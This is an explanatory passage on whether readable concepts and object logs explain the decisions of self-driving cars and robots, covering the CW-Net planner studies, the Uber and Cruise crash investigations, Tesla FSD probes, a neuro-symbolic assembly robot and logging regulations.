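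Experiments with ordinary instructions suggest how to design such a test. When Grant and colleagues gave π0.5 no instruction, its success rate fell from 93% to 6% on tasks where one scene allowed several goals. On tasks that mostly involved picking up one particular object, it fell from 91% to 32%, while OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 96% of the time without an instruction. Text had the most influence when the image left the goal open. A robot's own written reasoning usually describes the same scene that its cameras show, so the text and image will tend to suggest the same movement, and a robot that ignored its text would still appear to follow it. To detect this, researchers would have to change "mug near the edge" to "mug in the middle of the table" while leaving the mug at the edge. If the arm still takes the detour, the sentence did not cause it.

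## A road test and studies with people who read the concepts

A robot can't ignore its stated reasons if the stage that chooses its movements receives only those reasons. Researchers at MIT and the self-driving car company Motional rebuilt the last stage of a car's planner on this principle and tested it on a real car. They also ran experiments on whether the planner's concepts helped people understand what the car was doing. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) first described the design, called the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net). *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in September 2026, with new studies of people.

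### A planner that chooses by concepts

The car's perception module turned the sensor readings into a list of objects. The planner, a neural network, then used this list, the map and the route to produce a path. A VLA would instead go from camera images to steering in a single network. The car therefore already had an explicit record of what it perceived, and the opaque part was the planner.

The original planner has four parts. One summarises the scene as a vector h, and another proposes candidate paths τ₁ to τₖ. A third combines h with each path τᵢ to produce a vector zᵢ. The fourth, a final layer R, turns each zᵢ into a reward, which is higher the more closely the path resembles what a human driver would do. The car follows the path with the highest reward. Kenny and colleagues trained this planner on 80 hours of driving by human experts.

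CW-Net replaces R with two new layers:

cᵢ = C(zᵢ), then r′ᵢ = R′(cᵢ)

The concept classifier C scores each path on concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The new reward layer R′ receives only those scores, so the result is a concept bottleneck at the end of an existing network.

The researchers froze everything before C and trained the two new layers together. C learned from labelled driving scenes, 130 million of them according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. R′ learned to choose the same paths as the original planner, so CW-Net copies the planner's mistakes too, which suits the researchers' aim of explaining that planner.

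### The driving stayed the same, but most concept reports were wrong

Kenny and colleagues compared the two planners in simulation on nuPlan, a public collection of driving scenes. CW-Net's results were within 1% of the original planner's on every driving measure. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026), a Motional engineer who co-wrote the paper, also gives a difference of less than 1%, but describes it as a comparison with top driving algorithms. Tomov adds that the planner was an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps", including slightly worse performance than leading planners when starting from a stop.

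The concepts were far less accurate than the driving. On scenes held back from training, the 2024 preprint reports these averages across concepts:

| Measure | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 23% | Share of reports that were right |
| Recall | 77% | Share of true cases that the classifier reported |
| F1 | 0.31 | A combination of the two |
| Accuracy | 54% | Share of all answers that were right |

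If a concept were present in 100 scenes, a classifier with this precision and recall would report it in 77 of them, and also in about 258 scenes where it was absent. These figures are averages, and results varied between concepts. "Close to cyclist" did especially badly, with a precision of 0.00.

These figures also affect how a driver should read the dashboard, which showed each concept as a percentage. A driver who sees "approaching stopped vehicle: 80%" may well take it as an 80% chance that a stopped vehicle is ahead. If most reports are false, the real chance is usually much lower.

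MIT News writes that the large training set lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. However, The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that the published paper's supplementary results show classification errors.

### Whether the concepts explain the choice of path

Kenny and colleagues call the explanations "causally faithful" because the final choice depends only on the concepts. The explanations can be faithful even when the classifier's precision is low. If the classifier wrongly detects a stopped vehicle and the car brakes as a result, the dashboard shows the real cause of the braking, even though the concept fails the test of grounding.

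The low precision makes it less clear what the reward layer is using. More than three quarters of the concept reports were wrong, yet the driving hardly changed. If R′ used the concepts only for what their names mean, so many errors should have made the driving noticeably worse, so leakage is the more likely explanation.

The way the planner chooses a path supports the same conclusion. The concept labels, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", describe types of scene, and all the candidate paths belong to the same scene. If each concept had the same score for every path, all the paths would get the same reward, so the planner's choice must depend on how the scores differ between paths. Some of these differences fit the concept names. For example, a path that passes near a parked car could reasonably score higher on "close to another vehicle" than one that gives the car more room. But nothing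 in the design requires all the differences to fit the names.

The dashboard showed scores only for the chosen path. A driver could see that this path scored 72% on a concept, but not whether the rejected paths scored 70% or 5%. The displayed scores did help determine the car's behaviour, as the researchers say, but the driver couldn't compare the paths to see why the car chose this one.

In the track tests, Kenny and colleagues changed the car's surroundings but did not edit its concept scores. The tests show which surroundings do or don't make the car stop, but not whether a person could correct the car by correcting a concept. A more direct test would be to set "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero while the car is braking and see whether it drives on.

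### Parked cars and a traffic cone

The researchers tested the car on a closed course and a private lot. An experienced safety driver sat behind the wheel, with an engineer and a researcher on board. The dashboard showed a map with the detected objects, the planned path and the concept percentages.

At one location, the car kept stopping shortly before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver assumed the zone was the reason, but the score for "close to another vehicle" was high, which suggested that the car was reacting to parked cars nearby. When the driver moved the car further from them, the score fell and the car set off.

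The driver's new explanation was probably right, but this case can't support the claim of causal faithfulness. Here, the researchers used a variant of CW-Net with the parallel design that Koh and colleagues warned about in 2020, so the concept was a useful clue to why the car had stopped but did not affect the decision.

At another location, the car reliably stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The score for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place. They also compared the speed and concept score curves from the runs with and without the cone. After they aligned the curves in time, the differences were 1.12 and 1.6 on a measure that averaged more than 200 for random events.

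This result rules out the cone as the cause. It also fits the idea that the planner was responding to a vehicle that didn't exist. The test used the strict version of CW-Net, in which the concepts feed into the decision. But the result can't explain why the planner treated an empty stretch of track as a stopped vehicle. CW-Net can show that a scene resembles the training scenes labelled "approaching stopped vehicle", but, as Kenny and colleagues acknowledge, it can't show which features make it similar. An engineer would still have to find those features to fix the fault.

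### The cyclist

In the third situation, the driver approached a cyclist and switched on self-driving at whatever speed felt safe. The car stopped every time. Anyone watching would have concluded that it had detected the cyclist and stopped because of it.

The perception module had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked the input features to account for cyclists, so it chose paths that would have hit the cyclist. A set of built-in rules overruled the planner and stopped the car. MIT News describes these rules as an emergency braking procedure that took over when the car got too close.

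| Part of the car | What it did | What the driver could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Perception module | Detected the cyclist | A map of detected objects |
| Planner | Chose a path that would have hit the cyclist | "Close to cyclist" below 1% |
| Backup rules | Stopped the car | A safe stop |

The explicit perception log was readable and, in this case, correctly grounded. It was still misleading about why the car stopped, because the planner never used the cyclist entry. Someone who saw "cyclist detected" in the log, followed by a safe stop, would reasonably conclude that the detection had caused the stop.

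The concept scores exposed the gap because CW-Net computes them inside the planner, from the same vectors it uses to rank the paths. "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1% in every test. The driver gradually noticed this and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. This was sensible, but with one driver and no comparison group, it's hard to tell how much of the change came from the display and how much from growing experience with the car.

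A poor classifier could also have caused the low score, even if the planner represented the cyclist well. That would have been a reasonable guess, since the cyclist concept had a precision of 0.00 in simulation. In the preprint's conclusion, Kenny and colleagues suggest that there may have been too few training scenes with cyclists, or that their method of giving more weight to difficult examples hadn't worked. Only a later analysis traced the planner's failure to its missing inputs. An engineer could also have discovered this by reading the planner's list of inputs, but nobody had a reason to check it because the stops were safe.

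If the low score had been a false alarm, it would have caused some unnecessary caution. A false "close to cyclist" at 90% would be more dangerous, because it would reassure a driver that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. The classifier's mistakes were mostly of this second kind. On average, it reported concepts that were absent much more often than it missed concepts that were present.

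### What the first online study measured

A few drives with one safety driver can't show whether the explanations would help people in general, so for the preprint, Kenny and colleagues recreated the three situations online for 120 participants. One group saw CW-Net's explanations, and the control group saw generic ones so that both groups had a similar amount to take in. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with the driver's initial, mistaken idea of what was happening.

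The average rating was 3.37 in the group that saw the concepts and 5.46 in the control group, a difference of 1.58 standard deviations (Cohen's d). This is a very large effect for an experiment on explanations.

But the question made a large effect likely. The control group saw a car stop beside a cone and had no reason to doubt that the cone was the cause. The other group also saw that the car had detected a stopped vehicle. Participants who believed the display would therefore agree less with the driver, whether or not they understood the planner any better. In all three situations, believing the display also brought them closer to the truth, so the ratings can't separate good judgement from trust in the display.

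A fourth situation, which the researchers dropped, does help to separate them. In it, the displayed concept did not cause the car's behaviour, but participants still moved towards the display's explanation, as they did when it was right. This is a serious weakness when the classifier is wrong as often as this one, and more training for users might not remove it, because they usually cannot independently check what a planner is responding to.

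### Predicting what the car will do

The 2026 version has a better test, because participants had to predict the car's behaviour. The Rundown describes two online studies. One involved nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. The other compared the concepts with information about speed and steering, and had 99 participants after the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks.

That second comparison is more demanding than the one in the preprint because the comparison group had information about speed and steering, which also helps people predict what a car will do next. The researchers report that the concepts improved predictions, including during surprising events.

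According to MIT News, the situations came from Las Vegas roads. The 99-person study used recordings of a car driven by a person, so it didn't test whether anyone could use the concepts to take over from a self-driving car in time. The participants also watched on a screen and had nothing else to attend to.

These studies improve on the 2024 evidence because a prediction can be proved wrong in a way that agreement with an explanation can't. They cover a driver's understanding in the situations tested, and as The Rundown points out, nobody has shown that CW-Net reduces crashes.

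### When a clear model makes mistakes harder to catch

Predicting a system and catching its errors are different skills, and an older experiment shows how much they can differ. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) describes a series of tests in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Some saw the model's formula, with the weight it gave to each fact about an apartment, while others saw only its predictions. The researchers also varied whether the model used two facts or eight.

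People who saw the formula with two facts were best at working out what the model would predict, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely when that would have helped them. People who saw a formula were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes than people who saw none, seemingly because they had too much information to take in.

The formula in this experiment was completely faithful, since it was the model, and it was much simpler than anything in a self-driving car. If people can overlook a large error in a short formula, a driver may not notice when something is missing from a readable and faithful display. In the cyclist case, the driver had to notice that a number was close to zero when it should have been high, while the car was behaving well.

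Estimating apartment prices is very different from driving, and the participants had no experience as safety drivers. The result is best treated as a warning about the common assumption that people who can see how a system works will be better at spotting its mistakes.

### Which explanations help people

Other experiments suggest that the benefit depends on what an explanation contains. One, with 124 people, used a simple strategy game to compare two ways of explaining a trained agent. A heat map showed which parts of the game the agent was responding to, and a bar chart showed the rewards it expected from each choice. Compared with no explanation, the two together produced a statistically significant improvement in people's understanding of the agent, but neither did alone.

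This fits the distinction between what a robot perceived and why it acted. In Kenny and colleagues' car, the map of detected objects showed only what the car perceived. The concept scores added some information about why it acted, and the driver needed both to see that the planner was ignoring a cyclist the car had detected.

Follow-up questions can help too. In an experiment on driving decisions, some participants read a text that described and justified what the car did, and could then ask questions about it. They understood the decisions better than participants who had no explanation or could only ask questions. CW-Net's display shows only a fixed set of percentages, so a driver who wonders why "approaching stopped vehicle" is high can't get more information from it.

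More control over an explanation doesn't always lead to better understanding. Researchers let people explore how a model's output would change with different inputs, and varied how much control they had over the examples. Those with more control explored more widely, but the groups did not differ on a test of understanding. People with no control over the settings felt they understood the most.

In an experiment on energy forecasts, with language models standing in for human judges, fluent written explanations raised confidence but didn't improve accuracy on any of five tasks. A text with no useful content had the same effect on confidence. This is only weak evidence about human readers, but it shows why the generic text that Kenny and colleagues gave their control group was important. Without it, some of the difference between the groups might have come from having something to read.

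### Explanations that people prefer

People's preferences are also a poor guide to whether an explanation is faithful. Researchers asked 54 people to explain what a vehicle was doing in 14 driving scenarios, then had 382 others rate the explanations. The raters gave clearly higher scores to explanations in terms of goals, such as "it slowed down to let the other car merge", than to descriptions of what would have happened if something had been different.

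For the cyclist case, the most natural explanation of this kind would be "it stopped to avoid the cyclist". People would probably have rated it well, but it would have hidden the planner's failure. The accurate explanation, that the planner had no such goal and a separate rule stopped the vehicle, is longer and less satisfying. A company that chose explanations by how much passengers liked them could easily end up with the misleading one.

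Displays of what a car has detected have the same problem. In a small 2019 user study of a prototype display, seeing the detected objects helped people understand the situation. But that display would have shown Kenny and colleagues' cyclist correctly and made the driver more confident in a planner that couldn't respond to cyclists.

### Time to read and time to act

These findings assume that people have time to read the concepts. The Rundown reports that Kenny and colleagues note on their project page that drivers needed time to interpret CW-Net's probabilities, and that a display in a production car must not distract the driver. They also describe CW-Net as a proof of concept that they tested in limited scenarios with only one type of planner.

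A driver might spend two seconds looking at a percentage and working out what it means, and at 50 km/h the car covers about 28 metres in that time. In the cone tests, "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked only shortly before the car stopped, too late to give much warning. The cyclist score was low from the start of each approach, but the driver noticed this only over repeated runs, and a driver on a public road may approach a cyclist only once.

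The difficulty is greatest when a car fails silently, without asking the driver to take over. Researchers studied this kind of failure with 48 people in a driving simulator, projecting displays onto the view of the road to keep drivers aware of their surroundings. How well the displays improved takeovers depended on the driver's awareness of the situation. The experiment provides little evidence about concept scores in particular, but unlike the CW-Net studies, it measured whether people with more information took control successfully when they had to.

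An engineer reviewing a recording has none of these time limits. Tomov says the display helped the researchers understand and eventually resolve the stops beside the cone. They could replay the drive, compare runs and remove the cone to check their explanation. Low precision is also less of a problem in this use, because a false report wastes some of an engineer's time, whereas a driver may brake for it or wrongly rely on it.

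## Accident investigations and audit records

Accident investigators also work from recordings, and they can spend months on a few seconds of driving. A stored list of named objects could be very useful to them, even if nobody could read it in time to prevent the crash. Two crashes of self-driving cars, in 2018 and 2023, led to detailed public reports on what such lists contained. Both cars used separate stages to detect objects, predict their paths and plan a route.

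### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, with one operator on board. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the system's data from Uber. The NTSB used the data to reconstruct how the system had labelled the woman and where it had expected her to go:

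| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
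| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The system predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a typical goal for its label. Whenever the label changed, the system discarded the past positions. It assigned no goal to objects labeled "other", so it treated them as stationary, and it generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. As a result, each time the label for a woman walking across the road changed, the system treated her as a new object that was either stationary or about to move along the next lane.

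The system recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

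The record also allows an estimate of what a correct prediction would have achieved. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres from the point of collision. Within Uber's limits on braking, it needed about 42 metres to stop, ignoring any delay in the brakes. The system would therefore have had enough time to stop the car without emergency braking if it had predicted that the woman would keep walking.

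In the forward camera's video, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, but the stored detections show that the system had already been tracking something for more than three seconds by then. The NTSB found that a person at the site could see considerably better than the video suggests.

The labels were readable and affected the car's behaviour, but they were wrong. These errors were some of the investigators' best evidence. The operator did not see the labels, because her tablet showed only the route and the car's movement, and the first alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's past positions when its label changes.

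### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped, then drove on for about six metres with her underneath. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and filed the resulting analysis with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

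Exponent's engineers examined the Cruise car's data frame by frame. From 38 seconds before it hit the pedestrian until shortly after the Nissan hit her, the car labelled her correctly and tracked her under a single ID number. As she tumbled, it labelled her correctly only intermittently, the last time 0.3 seconds before it hit her. Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid hitting her, but a series of errors explained why it then drove on.

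Just before impact, the lidar sensors that the collision software relied on detected only the pedestrian's raised leg. The software located her at the side of the car and recorded a side impact, which triggered a pullover into the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but its stored map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the system rejected the position and moved the car forward.

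The system briefly detected the pedestrian's legs while she was under the car, but it never labelled or tracked them. Its list of objects had no entry for her when the car finally stopped dragging her. The car stopped because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the system treated as a malfunction.

Exponent also found from the stored data that the pedestrian's label, which had been unstable as in Tempe, did not contribute to the car driving on. The collision software treated everything other than a vehicle or large object as a pedestrian, so the missing label made no difference, unlike the error in her position.

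| Finding | Main evidence | Did it need a record of named objects? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's system kept discarding the woman's past positions | Labels and predicted paths over time, and the system's rules | Yes |
| Uber's system suppressed braking for a second | Log of the system's actions, and its rules | No |
| Uber's operator was looking down | Video from inside the car | No |
| Cruise's system recorded a side impact | The pedestrian's tracked position, and the collision rules | It needed her position, but not her label |
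| Cruise's system rejected its stopping place | The labelled map | Yes |
| Cruise's car stopped because of its wheels | Wheel-speed sensors and fault codes | No |

The object records helped explain both crashes but did not prevent either, because the software acted on the wrong entries within seconds and nobody was in a position to correct them. The mislabelled lane edge is a partial exception because it was on the map before the crash, and someone checking the map could have found and fixed it.

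Outsiders also depended on what Cruise chose to release. Stanford CIS (2024) noted that the published version of Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted. Koopman's (2024) separate account of the crash relied mostly on that analysis and the law firm's accompanying report. Exponent itself relied on data from Cruise and did not guarantee that they were complete.

The law firm, Quinn Emanuel, found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Cruise's representatives did not mention it in those meetings. They played or tried to play the full video, but connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. California suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars three weeks later. Cruise recalled its software in November because of how the cars behaved after a collision, according to the National Highway Traffic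 Safety Administration (NHTSA).

### What is public about Tesla crashes

The obvious comparison is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise. Tesla has described the versions released since early 2024 as end-to-end networks. Several US investigations in 2025 and 2026 concern FSD, but their public documents contain much less about what the system perceived.

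The most detailed account is NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which covers nine crashes in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. NHTSA found additional crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each one FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". Tesla can therefore provide some information about individual objects. But the summary does not separate the crashes in which FSD lost track of the vehicle from those in which it never detected it. Data like Uber's would have shown which had happened in each crash. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented a uniform analysis of crashes, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

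These crashes are also a poor test of end-to-end driving because the investigation includes older versions of FSD. A fatal crash in November 2023 predated the versions Tesla calls end-to-end.

In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for more evidence on each crash, including annotated video, recreations of what the driver's screen would have displayed, and drawings of the planned path with relevant road users (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). This material could look much like the Uber timeline, but it would explain the car's behaviour only if FSD plans its path from the displayed objects. CW-Net's test car did not do this with the cyclist.

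Investigators can answer some questions about a crash without a record of what the car perceived. In June 2026, a Tesla left a street in Katy, Texas, and hit a house, killing a woman inside. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that the driver told police FSD was on. According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the car's data indicate that the driver had overridden FSD by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Investigators needed only the pedal data and the system's status to establish this. The preliminary report does not describe what FSD had detected.

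*Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes another case, in which partly redacted Tesla data show that driver assistance was on when a car crossed a median and killed a man.

The public record does not allow a fair comparison of the two kinds of system. The Uber report comes from a completed investigation with extensive company data, while the public findings on FSD come from unfinished investigations or redacted records. The lack of detail about FSD may therefore be due to timing and disclosure rather than to end-to-end networks. With the recorded video and the exact version of the network, engineers could in principle rerun the network on the seconds before a crash and probe its activations. None of the agencies' published documents on these crashes describes such an analysis.

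### A screw, a hole and a torque limit

Investigators who used the Uber and Cruise records also had to learn the systems' rules from company documents and engineers. In *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI*, Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari (2026), all Bosch researchers, propose a design in which a robot stores its rules alongside its facts in readable form. They illustrate it with a robot that fastens a screw on a car assembly line, but report no experiment to show how well the design works.

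The robot first builds a list of statements, each with a source and usually a confidence score. The list includes these:

| Statement | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| screw_12 is a screw | Vision-language model | 0.93 |
| screw_12 has an M3 thread (3 mm across) | Vision-language model | 0.70 |
| hole_A is a threaded hole | Vision-language model | 0.88 |
| hole_A has an M3 thread | Design file | 1.00 |
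| hole_A is in aluminium alloy 6061 | Stored knowledge | 1.00 |
| tool_1 is of the Phillips type | Vision-language model | 0.82 |

The planner then looks up the rules for this screw and hole. It finds that the two are compatible, the job needs a Phillips driver, and the maximum torque, or turning force, is 0.6 newton-metres (Nm). The torque limit comes from a table that lists a value for each combination of thread size and material. An investigator could trace the limit back to the table entry and the facts used to select it.

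The resulting plan is to pick up the screw, align it, insert it, tighten it to no more than 0.6 Nm, and verify the torque. The system checks every action against the rules before sending it to the robot's controller. The robot also stops tightening if the torque rises too steeply as the screw turns, which can mean the screw has gone in at an angle and is damaging the thread. It then reverses, realigns the screw and tries again, and escalates the problem if that fails.

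The system can also propose changes to its stored knowledge, such as lowering the torque limit from 0.60 to 0.55 Nm after repeated thread problems. An expert has to review these changes before they take effect.

### What checking the plan proves

A formal check of this plan proves a conditional statement:

If the facts F are true and the model M is correct, then the plan satisfies the constraints C.

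Here F is the list of statements about the scene, M describes what each action does, and C contains rules such as the torque limit. A program can prove the whole statement without checking the screw itself. The proof would still be valid if F were false, but it would then establish nothing about what the robot will do. NEUPRO's safety rules depend on its detectors in the same way.

Wickramarachchi and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that plans are checkable "with respect to the abstract model and stated assumptions". In their conclusion they promise "verifiable guarantees for safety and compliance", which needs the same qualification. The model can also fail, for example if it assumes the screw stays in the gripper but the screw slips.

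If the confidence scores were accurate probabilities and the errors were independent, the vision-language model's four readings in the table would all be correct only about 47% of the time. The numbers are illustrative, and accuracy could be much higher in a factory that uses only one type of screw. But a log containing only "plan verified" would omit this uncertainty.

A confidence of 1.00 means that the design file specifies an M3 hole, but the actual hole may differ because someone loaded the file for a different product or a worn tool cut the hole badly. The printed list of statements also omits the shape of the screw's head, which the rule for choosing the driver depends on. The omission may be for brevity, but in a real audit record it would leave the choice of a Phillips driver with no visible basis.

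### A misread thread size

Suppose the screw is M2.5, half a millimetre thinner than M3, and the vision-language model classifies it as M3 with a confidence of 0.70. The planner then marks the screw as compatible with the hole, and the plan passes every check.

The thin screw then slides into the hole and barely grips the thread. The torque stays far below 0.6 Nm and never rises steeply, so the robot stays within both limits. The log contains a valid proof and a movement within the limits, but the screw is loose. The last step, verifying the torque, would catch the error if it required a minimum torque, but Wickramarachchi and colleagues do not specify what this step checks.

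A screw that is too thick would be easier to catch. If an M4 screw is misread as M3, it will probably jam at the mouth of the hole, and the steep rise in torque will stop the robot. The torque sensor can detect this error because it does not depend on the camera's reading.

The planner can also avoid relying on low-confidence facts. The proposal gives no threshold, but one of 0.8 would flag the 0.70 reading, and the robot could then measure the screw again or ask a person. A threshold would not help if the model misread the thread with a confidence of 0.95, which can happen when a detector has learned a reasoning shortcut.

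A misreading could also affect the review of stored knowledge. If the system misreads M4 screws as M3 and they repeatedly jam in M3 holes, the log will contain a series of thread problems with M3 screws. The system might then propose the lower limit of 0.55 Nm, and an expert who saw only the log might approve it, but the screws would continue to jam. To find the real cause, the expert would need the camera images or an independent measurement of the screws.

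The design also updates the perception network from experience, but experts review only the stored knowledge. A person can interpret a change in a stored value from 0.60 to 0.55, but not a change to millions of network weights. An audit record would therefore need to identify the network version behind each statement and keep the sensor data that the network used.

### What rules and standards require

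Existing rules require much less than this. IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 for several groups, including accident investigators. A manufacturer can use the levels to specify what a robot should record, but the standard does not require any particular level.

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, and providers must keep them for at least six months. For most high-risk systems, the Act does not specify which events to log, so it does not clearly require a list of perceived objects. It also leaves most requirements for cars to separate vehicle legislation.

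As passed in 2024, the Act would have applied these duties from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

For cars, UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping requires data storage that records events such as when the lane-keeping system switches on or off, issues a takeover request to the driver, or begins an emergency manoeuvre. Investigators could use these entries to establish who was in control in a case like Katy, but not to discover that a system had switched between "vehicle" and "other" for the same pedestrian, as Uber's did.

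The United States has fewer requirements for partial automation, the category that includes FSD. NTSB (2026) reported on two fatal crashes of Fords in hands-free mode and identified the lack of federal data-recording requirements as a safety issue. It called for requirements to record crash data and send automatic crash notifications.
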